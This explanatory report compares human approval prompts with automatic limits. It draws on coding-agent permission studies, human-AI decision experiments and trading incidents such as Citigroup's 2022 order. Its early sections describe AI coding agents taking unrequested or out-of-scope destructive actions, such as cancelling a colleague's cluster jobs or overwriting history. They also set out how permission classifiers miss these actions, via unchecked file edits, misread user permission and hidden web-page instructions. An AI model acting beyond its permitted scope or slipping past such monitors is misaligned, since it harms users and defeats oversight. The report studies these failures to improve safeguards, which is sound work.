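Green accepts that better design would help but doubts that it can fully solve the problem. Agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and judging the software's prediction can be harder than making one. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. If a use of software is unjust, even a perfect reviewer could not correct that.

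The argument about prediction is much stronger for some decisions than for others. A judge has no obvious way to tell that a particular risk score is too high, but a trader can see that 20,000 shares is ten times the usual order without out-predicting a program, provided the screen shows the usual order. Design therefore helps most when people can recognise a mistake once they see the relevant fact.

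### Where the two sides part

The disagreement comes down to five questions, most of which evidence can help to answer.

1. Do approvers catch errors? Green and Mitchell's group expect them to miss too many.
2. Can approvers act in time? A gate buys time by making an action wait, but some actions lose their value if they wait, and some harm comes from many ordinary actions that add up.
3. Do gates survive commercial pressure? A company bears the cost of delay on every harmless request and benefits only on the rare harmful one. It may also keep a gate in name alone. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that when regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a role, companies have an incentive to claim a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person does.
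4. Does a signature have value if it catches nothing? Crootof and colleagues think a person can serve other purposes, such as taking responsibility or preserving dignity. Green thinks an ineffective signature is worse than none when it reassures the public and draws blame away from those who chose the system. This is partly a question of values, so catch rates alone won't settle it.
5. Can better design repair the failures? If it can, the critics have mainly shown that organisations build bad gates. If approvers still miss most errors with clear screens, few requests and enough time, the case for automatic limits becomes much stronger.

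## Do people catch errors when asked to approve? The experiments

### A dangerous command behind an ordinary prompt

In Anthropic's trial, 1,053 testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A research vendor had recruited them, and they thought they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in an environment that existed only for the study, and approving the planted command did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

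The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the two counts of commands on which the tester and classifier disagreed. The other counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it let through.

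Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomized how late the dangerous command appeared, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The early figure is in some ways more worrying, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands before they had much time to tire. Showing them fewer prompts would therefore have prevented only a small share of the misses.

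Experiments may understate how careful developers are on their own machines, because testers have little reason to protect somebody else's disposable environment, although knowing that someone is watching should make them more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about their everyday use of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't.

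People reported their own habits in the survey, and Wu and colleagues discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had filled them in too quickly, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. But the survey makes it harder to dismiss the trial's results by saying that the hired testers didn't care.

Even attentive people can miss errors, because an approval prompt usually shows a command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and uninformative approval prompts played a part in 31 of them. One example it gives is a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains, and a developer could read the prompt carefully without learning what that code is. Anthropic's planted commands were openly dangerous, so people might catch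 even fewer disguised ones.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the classifier in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged them. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

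This comparison is much weaker evidence than the trial. Suppose each arrangement covered 1,000 sessions, six of which caused serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the others, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the arrangements were equally safe. Anthropic does not give the numbers that would rule this out.

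Users also chose their own arrangement, and anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves put the most dangerous work in the manual group. The model that graded the sessions may also have made mistakes, but these would explain the gap only if they affected one group more than the other.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was arguing for a change to it, so outside evidence matters. Some came from firms working with the company. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested attacks in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions for the agent, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running with the classifier. This is weak evidence for the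 classifier, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks.

### When the danger depends on what the user meant

Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real oversteps in earlier tests. Anthropic found that in most of these cases the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

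In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built an independent test around this kind of ambiguity. Its 128 requests ask an agent to cancel jobs on a shared computer cluster, delete old files or code branches, or restart services. One request is "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Each request has a fixed list of things the agent may act on, and these are mixed in with similar things it must leave alone, such as a colleague's job.

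The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of the 142 that went beyond the permitted targets, Claude Code let through 115, or 81%. Many never reached the classifier because Claude Code does not check direct edits to files inside the project. Of the actions it did examine, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict the 17%, because they designed their requests to be hard. Their test also kept the simulated cluster's job list in an editable project file, which made the unchecked route unusually easy to take. Still, the 70% excludes that route and is far above the 11% of planted commands that the classifier missed in the August trial.

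Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 requests in November on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code, from the Chinese company Alibaba, approved 28 of 35. Codex's checker blocked 7% of the forbidden actions and 10% of the permitted ones, so it did no better than chance on these requests. Replacing the checkers with stronger models did not solve the problem. Claude Code's checker missed fewer out-of-scope actions, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts and the product treats a refusal as a block.

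The checkers' misses were understandable, because for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a named user and project. On the same recorded actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms also fell.

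A second comparison, across ten model settings, separated the rule from the facts. With neither, the checkers missed 58% of out-of-scope actions. Showing them what the agent's earlier commands had returned, such as who owned each job, left the rate at 62%. Stating the rule alone brought it down to 9%, and providing both brought it to 2%. Knowing that a job belongs to Alex is useless to a checker that doesn't know whether Alex's jobs are off limits. (The limits came from the test's answer key, so they were complete in a way that an ordinary user's instructions would seldom be.)

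Neither team asked people to approve these actions, so nobody knows whether people would have done better. But the user has an advantage here that was missing in Anthropic's trial. Someone who asks an agent to cancel old jobs usually knows that she meant her own, and she could refuse to cancel a colleague's if the prompt named the owner. The classifier's 89% therefore applies to commands that look dangerous to anyone, and is not evidence that software beats people at recognising harmless-looking actions the user never wanted. When Yang and colleagues gave the stated limits to the agents themselves, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs.

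### People who intervene in the wrong places

The coding testers mostly failed by approving when they shouldn't have. People can also intervene often and make decisions worse, as Green argued about judges who override risk scores. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested this with 292 people, about half of them students at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Each participant received predictions of how 20 American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. The predictions came from a statistical model or from another person, and the experimenters matched the two for accuracy. Participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate answer.

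Of 292 randomly assigned participants, 108 had to submit each prediction of a student's percentile rank unchanged, and the other 184 could adjust it first. The unchanged predictions missed the true rank by 17.4 percentile points on average, and the predictions that people could adjust missed by 18.0, a small but statistically significant increase in error.

These participants changed 63% of the predictions even though the form came already filled in, so they were not rubber-stamping. But they adjusted only 60% of the worst predictions, which were at least 26 points off, compared with 64% of those closer to the truth. They also made smaller changes to the very bad predictions they did adjust.

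Participants had little chance of doing better, because they saw the same nine facts about each student as the model used, including family income bracket, favourite subject and career plans. Nothing on the screen distinguished students who did far better than those facts suggested, so participants had no particular reason to suspect the worst predictions. They also never learned the true scores during the experiment. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts, or people with additional information, might have intervened more usefully.

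Participants were more confident in their submitted answers when they could adjust the predictions, rating their confidence at 48 out of 100 compared with 41 when they could not. They also chose the model over the human adviser more often, in about 73% of cases instead of 66%. Yet being able to make changes made the results slightly less accurate, so the added confidence and reliance on software are close to the false assurance that Green describes.

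### Reasons that persuade without informing

A natural remedy is to give approvers the software's reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, using a real competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. They had 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screen 48 entries to a global health challenge. Some entries came with no AI advice, some with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some with a recommendation and a written rationale.

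When GPT-4 rejected an entry on a factual criterion, which screeners could check, adding a rationale made no significant difference to how often they followed its advice. On criteria that called for opinion, they followed the advice 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts were as susceptible as the volunteers. Screeners who clicked around more while considering a factual rejection were more likely to overrule it, though the extra effort may not have caused them to disagree.

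The rationales led screeners to follow advice more often but do not seem to have helped them tell good advice from bad. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the study, reported that screeners made better decisions with AI advice than without it, but that adding rationales produced no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the most recent version's finding that bare recommendations improved decisions while rationales did not. Screeners who read rationales were more likely to reject entries that an independent expert panel wanted to keep, and less likely to correctly refuse bad advice ("productive overrides").

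Asking people to form their own view first, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, may not be enough to stop them from neglecting their own knowledge once they see the AI's reasoning. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants made a paid decision about each candidate before they saw any AI advice. Seeing the AI's reasoning still led them to make less use of what only they knew.

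An explanation can lead people to override a system when it exposes a defect they recognise and object to. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as lenders with an AI system that predicted which borrowers would default. When an explanation revealed that the system had marked people down for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable.

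When participants' bonuses depended on loan repayment, they asked for the system's predictions and avoided its explanations. Lending staff who are paid by repayments may therefore have no reason to look at explanations, even when their bank's system provides them. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals who made hiring and lending decisions were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

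### Who is better at the task

Results from single experiments depend heavily on the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in an advisory-only system.

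Vaccaro and colleagues compared these different tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but somewhat worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The shortfall against the better of the two was slightly larger in tasks where people chose among fixed options.

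The first comparison is useful to an organisation that relies on people and is considering buying software to advise them. An organisation deciding whether to have a person approve its software's decisions needs to know whether the two together do better than the software alone.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks that one research team ran on the same type of screen, two of which show the contrast clearly.

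| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the software. Someone who knows birds can tell when the AI's answer is clearly wrong, but a person who does barely better than chance at judging hotel reviews will also be bad at choosing which of the AI's answers to reject.

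This finding supports Green's doubts about reviewers who predict less well than the software they check. It isn't conclusive, because most of these experiments measured average accuracy, while a gate may exist to prevent a few very serious mistakes. Sele and Chugunova's participants also failed to prevent the worst errors, but they had no way to recognise them.

People may also be able to learn more than the pooled experiments show. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the experiments and found that a typical one lasted a single session of about 30 decisions, in which participants got no practice and weren't shown the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 published studies included a condition in which participants learned how each case had turned out.

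People working with AI clearly did badly when they saw explanations but never learned the outcomes (*g* = −0.31). When they had both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but its uncertainty interval included zero. None of the studies compared the two conditions directly, so something else about the studies with feedback could explain the difference. It is still plausible that feedback makes explanations more useful, because an explanation helps only a reader who can judge whether explanations like it tend to be right, and people learn that from seeing outcomes. A developer who approves a command usually learns the outcome only if something breaks.

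### Radiologists who read the scan themselves

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening had much better results. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists, the usual practice in Sweden, or by radiologists working with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most scans then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could have been due to chance.

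The trial is strong evidence that radiologists can do better with AI software than without it, as experts did in most of the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues. It is weaker evidence for having a radiologist check the software's output, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone.

Even so, a radiologist in this trial had a far better chance of correcting the software than a developer at a permission prompt. The radiologist looks at the scan itself and can find a tumour the software did not mark or judge a marked area harmless, while a developer sees the text of a command and has to imagine its effects. Radiologists also have years of training in reading scans, and later tests show whether the women they recalled had cancer.

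Radiologists rarely find a problem either, as fewer than one in 100 women who attend screening have breast cancer. Rarity therefore does not explain the difference. But finding those few cases is a radiologist's job, whereas an approval prompt interrupts a developer's other work, and clicking "approve" is the quickest way to get back to it.

### Where an approver has a real chance

People can see all the evidence an automated system uses and still fail to improve on its accuracy. In face-matching experiments, participants decide whether two photographs show the same person, using the same photographs as the software. In the earlier studies that *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews, people with AI advice were never more accurate than the AI alone. Experienced radiologists are skilled at reading scans, but most people are not particularly good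 at comparing strangers' faces.

An approver therefore needs trained skill or information that the software lacks. Bird identification seems to be an example of skill. The cluster jobs could be an example of information, provided the prompt shows whose job the agent is about to cancel. The permission checkers benefited most from having the rule that applied to an action, and once they had it, the facts about the action helped further. A user who already knows the rule still needs the prompt to supply those facts. When the screen shows only the proposal and a fluent argument for it, as it did for some of the competition screeners, a person has to judge mainly by the argument.

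Approvers also need an incentive to check. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that overseers become harder and more expensive to motivate as software becomes more reliable. If a program makes one serious mistake in 10,000 actions, an approver who approves everything without reading it will be right 9,999 times, and an employer who checks a few hundred of those approvals will probably find nothing wrong. Paying approvers for speed makes the problem worse, and Chan's study of lenders shows that paying for the wrong outcome can lead people to avoid information they need.

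The maintainer who refused the malicious code in the UK AI Security Institute's incident had nearly all of these advantages: the code itself, the skill to read it, and a project worth protecting. None of the experiments put approvers in a similar position and counted how many harmful actions they stopped. The low catch rate in Anthropic's trial is therefore good evidence that the permission prompts developers click through every day work poorly, but it doesn't show how well a skilled approver would do with few requests and a clear view of the consequences.

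## The Citigroup order of May 2022: a trader's approvals and automatic limits compared

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created orders to sell $444 billion. The trader clicked to proceed three times in under three minutes. Automatic limits stopped most of the orders, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest. The two UK regulators' notices record what happened at each check, so readers can compare the trader's approvals with the automatic limits on the same order.

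### A mistake that the screen seemed to confirm

That morning a client asked to sell 24,800 lots of futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares in many countries. The trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so the trader planned to hedge by selling shares, starting with $58 million of European stocks.

Traders could normally build such a basket of shares with a spreadsheet tool, but it wasn't working, so the trader typed the order into the order management system. The system accepted either a dollar value or a quantity of index units, and the trader entered the intended dollar value, 58 million, as the quantity. Each unit cost about $7,684, so the system built a basket of 349 orders across 13 countries, worth more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

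The trader then checked the total in a field that multiplied the quantity by the index's closing price from the previous day. The data feed for that price was down, so the system used −1 instead. As the FCA explains, the field showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected, and they clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

So the trader did check the order, but a software fault made the check falsely reassuring. If the field had gone blank when it lost its data, the trader would have had to look for the total somewhere else.

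### Two boxes in forty seconds

The order management system then showed a pop-up box with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down.

The $100 million soft block on baskets was meant to catch this kind of mistake, and the order triggered it. But the warning also relied on the missing market data, so instead of showing the basket's total value (the "Wave notional"), it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". It was also at the bottom of the list. One data failure had therefore weakened two of the checks that depended on the trader.

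The crowded box is only part of the explanation, because the trader didn't need to read all 711 lines. A $58 million basket of 349 orders averages about $166,000 each, so a single line showing an order above the $50 million soft limit was enough to show that something was badly wrong.

The second box showed the 291 remaining orders, worth about $196 billion. That was more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell, and this time the figure was correct. The trader clicked "OK". Neither notice explains why the trader approved the orders despite this figure, but the times suggest that the trader barely looked at it. The first box appeared at 08:56 and orders began reaching the execution system at 08:56:40, so the two approvals together took about 40 seconds at most.

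Habit may have played a part. In November 2020, the same kind of pop-up had correctly warned a trader on the same desk that the system would apply price limits to a set of orders. A software update had imposed the limits by mistake. The trader closed the box, sent the orders and noticed the problem only when they were slow to complete. The trader explained that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the screen may have trained traders to dismiss its warnings.

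### What each check stopped

The hard blocks in the order management system rejected any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion.

The other 291 orders went to Citigroup's execution system, which rejected seven because data was missing or markets were closed for the holiday. These rejections stopped $7 billion in sales but had nothing to do with the size of the orders. The system passed the remaining 284 to an algorithm that would spread the sales over the rest of the day.

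While the algorithm was selling, four automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. A limit on how quickly the system sent messages generated 234 alerts, so it seems to have caused most of the suspensions. Another control suspended eight orders, worth $2.4 billion, because the share price had moved 15% since the order arrived. These two controls reacted to the speed of the selling and the movement in prices, and neither tested whether an order was the right size.

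| Check | Who or what decided | Value it could have stopped | Value it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value field on the order screen | Trader | $444bn | $0 |
| Hard blocks on single orders | Software | $444bn | $248bn |
| Box of 711 warnings | Trader | $444bn | $0 |
| Final confirmation | Trader | $196bn | $0 |
| Acceptance by the execution system | Software | $196bn | $7bn |
| Alerts during execution | Monitoring staff | $189bn | $0 |
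| Suspensions during execution | Software | $189bn | $163bn |
| Separate risk screen | Trader | $24.6bn | At least $23.2bn |

The regulators rounded their figures, so the amounts do not add up exactly. The algorithm had also sold small parts of most of the suspended orders before the controls stopped them, but the last row counts only the 42 orders that were still running when the trader cancelled.

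The automatic checks stopped about 94% of the basket by value, while the trader's three approvals stopped none of it. If Citigroup had removed both boxes and kept the hard blocks, the same orders would have gone to the market. The 94% figure overstates how well the automatic checks worked, however, because the $24.6 billion they did not stop was still more than 400 times what the trader meant to sell.

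Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Mellor (2022) reported in *One Citi trader’s bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash in European shares* that Sweden's main index fell 7.9%. Treasury & Risk (2022) reported that the fall briefly wiped €300 billion off European shares. The regulators say only that the fall "coincided" with Citigroup's sales, but some other investors probably lost money by selling in those few minutes, so the $48 million is unlikely to be the whole cost.

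### Why the monitoring desks did not act

Within six seconds of receiving the first orders, the execution system had generated 284 alerts, one for each order, because every order exceeded $25 million. The alerts appeared on a monitoring screen but did not hold back any orders. The screen also showed that the orders came from a single trader.

The desk that normally watched this screen was understaffed, and Citigroup had spent a year trying to fill a vacancy there. At 08:48, because of planned leave, that desk had handed monitoring over to another desk, which usually monitored orders from outside clients. When prices fell, the covering desk answered clients' questions, called Citigroup's trading desks and searched the news for a cause. It did not connect the fall in prices to the alerts on its own system. A senior manager told the covering desk about Citigroup's role after the trader had cancelled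 the orders.

A second team watched for signs of disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. At 09:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation, the team emailed the covering desk. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

While the covering desk was inattentive, orders that had only produced an alert kept selling. Suspended orders did no further harm because they stayed on hold until someone released them. If the execution system had held every order above $25 million in this way, the desk's inattention would have delayed the whole sale. This is an advantage of a gate over monitoring, although approval fatigue could erode it.

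### The screen that revealed the mistake

At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader expected to see a $1.075 billion exposure that would gain from rising share prices. Instead, the screen showed that Citigroup stood to gain from falling prices, with a position that was already $800 million and growing rapidly in European shares.

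The trader went back to the order management system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after placing them. If the $800 million consisted entirely of mistaken sales, Citigroup sold another $600 million while the trader traced the problem and tried to cancel the orders. The algorithm limited the damage by spreading the orders over the day instead of offering everything at once.

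Both the final confirmation and the risk screen gave the trader accurate information, but only the risk screen led the trader to notice the error. One likely reason is that the trader opened the risk screen to check a particular figure, but had to clear the confirmation box to finish a task. The risk screen also showed Citigroup's actual position, which had the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. A trader who expects a position that gains from rising prices may notice one in the opposite direction more readily than a few extra digits.

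The trader's cancellation is evidence for human oversight but not for approval gates, because it came after the sales had begun. It probably prevented much further harm, since at least $23.2 billion of orders could still execute and the monitoring desk could release the suspended ones. The automatic controls might have suspended more orders as prices moved, so nobody knows how much of the $23.2 billion Citigroup would have sold.

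### The limit that New York had and London lacked

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by May 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have rejected all 349 orders before any reached the execution system, but Citigroup had never introduced it there.

Citigroup's London operation had another hard block, which rejected any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, but it applied only to orders that bypassed the trading algorithms. The FCA found that the block would have stopped every order in the mistaken basket if it had covered them.

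Some of the limits that did apply were too loose. The hard block on a single order was set at $2 billion, more than 30 times the value of the basket the trader meant to sell. The control that suspended orders after a price movement was set at 5% until March 2020, when staff raised it to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed it again before the incident. The PRA concluded that a 5% threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

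Staff elsewhere in the business also changed limits without the required permission. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders changed the maximum order value about 985 times in a system that quoted prices to clients. They did not know that a risk committee had to approve the changes, 31 of which raised the limit.

An automatic control can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off some duplicate checks in its order router, and a software bug also disabled a control against repeated orders. Four months later, the router generated more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. The disabled control could no longer produce an alert, so it was an exchange that spotted the problem. Staff then had to cancel the parent order by hand.

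### What Citigroup already knew

In August 2020, almost two years before the incident, Citigroup's auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa were right to override the soft blocks in several systems, including the one the trader later used. They warned that mistaken orders could go through and disrupt the market.

Another audit that November examined the business that included the trader's desk. It tested 31 controls, of which 28 were manual and only three automated. The auditors considered 61% of them effective. That same year, the PRA wrote to firms, including Citigroup, about the importance of automatic preventive controls and of hard and soft blocks on large trades.

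Citigroup also tested its controls one system at a time. It never ran a test that overrode a soft warning and followed the order through the later systems to the exchange. Such a test could have shown what would happen if a trader clicked through the warning without reading it.

### Fines and repairs

In May 2024 the FCA fined the London broker £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% reduction for settling. The PRA's penalty covered four years of weak trading controls as well as the incident. BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) announced a further fine of €12.975 million on Citigroup's German arm. Sims and Huebner reported for Reuters that this fine related to the same mistaken orders.

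In a statement quoted in *Citigroup fined millions in UK over 'fat-finger' trading error* (Butler, 2024), Citigroup called the incident "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". The PRA agreed that the trader's typing mistake was the immediate cause, and its press release called the trader experienced. But the FCA considered the missing basket limit the core of the firm's breach. It based its fine on the relevant desks' revenue since May 2013, the month New York got the limit.

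Within eleven days of the order, Citigroup made four changes, all to automatic limits. It cut the hard block on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million on 5 May and returned the price-movement control to 5% the next day. On 13 May it added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London and extended the 95% volume limit to orders that went through the algorithms. An independent review that the PRA ordered in July 2022 found that the firm had taken positive action to prevent a similar incident, but that its testing of algorithms was still inadequate.

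Neither regulator dismissed asking traders to confirm orders as pointless. The FCA wrote that well-designed pop-ups help traders "pause, reflect and appropriately review" an order. ESMA (2024) launched an EU-wide review of pre-trade controls after the flash crash. Its later guidance makes hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

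### How much one order can prove

The incident became public because the approvals failed. If the trader had clicked "Cancel all", there would have been no flash crash and probably no fine. Citigroup's traders may have caught many other mistakes at the same dialog box, so the case can't be used to estimate how often soft blocks catch mistakes. It can't be used to estimate the hard blocks' false-alarm rate either, because the notices don't report how many legitimate orders those blocks rejected.

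The trader was also an unusual approver because they had made the mistake and were checking their own work after a faulty field had seemed to confirm it. The later approvals were not independent checks, since the trader could bring the same false belief to each. A colleague who had never seen the −58,000,000 might have reacted differently to a total of $196 billion.

The Citigroup case shows that displaying the correct total is not enough. An experienced trader approved a figure thousands of times too large, on a screen that showed little else. The case also supports putting a hard block behind any approval that could cause very large losses, because a suitable block would have stopped the whole basket no matter how carelessly the trader clicked.

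The new $4 billion basket limit would miss some costly errors, such as a $580 million basket typed in place of a $58 million one. That basket would probably also pass the limits on single orders if it were spread over hundreds of stocks. The soft block at $100 million would still produce a warning, but the outcome would depend on whether the trader read it.

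## Other trading incidents: absent checks, late reactions and repeated sign-off

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, traded for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Nobody at Knight had a chance to stop the orders before they reached the market, whereas the Citigroup trader had several chances to stop a bad order.

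### Knight Capital: no gate, and people who came too late

Knight Capital's trouble began when a technician installed new code on only seven of its order router's eight servers, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator. The router is the program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new code activated the old function on that server.

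Power Peg originally stopped once a customer's order was filled, because the program counted the shares as it traded them. Knight moved the counting to another part of the program in 2005 and never retested the function. In 2012 it therefore kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of its own, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

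Asking someone to approve each customer order would not have helped, because the 212 orders were genuine and an attentive approver would have been right to pass them. No one could have approved the router's own orders one at a time either, since they resulted in about 1,500 trades a second.

A person could have done more good a few days earlier, when Knight installed the code. The SEC found that no second technician reviewed the installation and that Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. It concluded that "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the losses. That is easy to say afterwards, but it is plausible here, because the reviewer would have had a definite question to answer: is the new code on all eight servers? (A short program that compared the servers could have answered it too.)

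Knight's staff also had warnings that morning. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Trading did not require a reply, so it began on time.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that had a limit of $2 million. Their risk screen did not show the limit or give automatic alerts, so they had to know the limit already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Above all, Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The router built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both purchases and sales. At the average rate, it would have passed $2 million in about a second, and even an automatic block set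 at $200 million would have stopped it in under a minute and a half.

The first repair made the problem worse because staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too. They were looking for the fault while the router was still trading, and Knight had given them no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. People with a kill switch may hesitate to use it if they think they are about to fix the problem, particularly when using it would also stop trading for customers.

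In an earlier, smaller incident in October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The firm changed the system responsible and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised the firm for fixing that fault without considering whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### The flash crash: one pause for everyone, and many separate ones

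During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automatic pauses gave traders time to think, with mixed results, whereas Knight's staff had to think while the losses mounted. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, published their joint findings on the crash that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The selling program at the centre of the crash belonged to a mutual fund group. It was set to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, and to account for 9% of trading volume regardless of price. It finished in about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the same group had made a similarly large sale using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. The different method may explain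 the slower pace, but markets were also much calmer then.

By 2:45 p.m. offers to buy the futures contract had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems then triggered the five-second halt that Bostrom cites. They stopped matching orders whenever the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sell orders and push the price beyond a set range. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the halt. Some selling pressure eased, new buyers came in, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

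In individual shares, by contrast, many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their own systems to pause after a sharp price move, so that traders and risk managers could assess the market before resuming. This is close to an approval gate, because trading waits until a person agrees to continue. Staff had reasonable questions about whether the prices they were seeing were real or came from faulty data, how much more risk the firm could bear, and whether exchanges would later cancel the trades.

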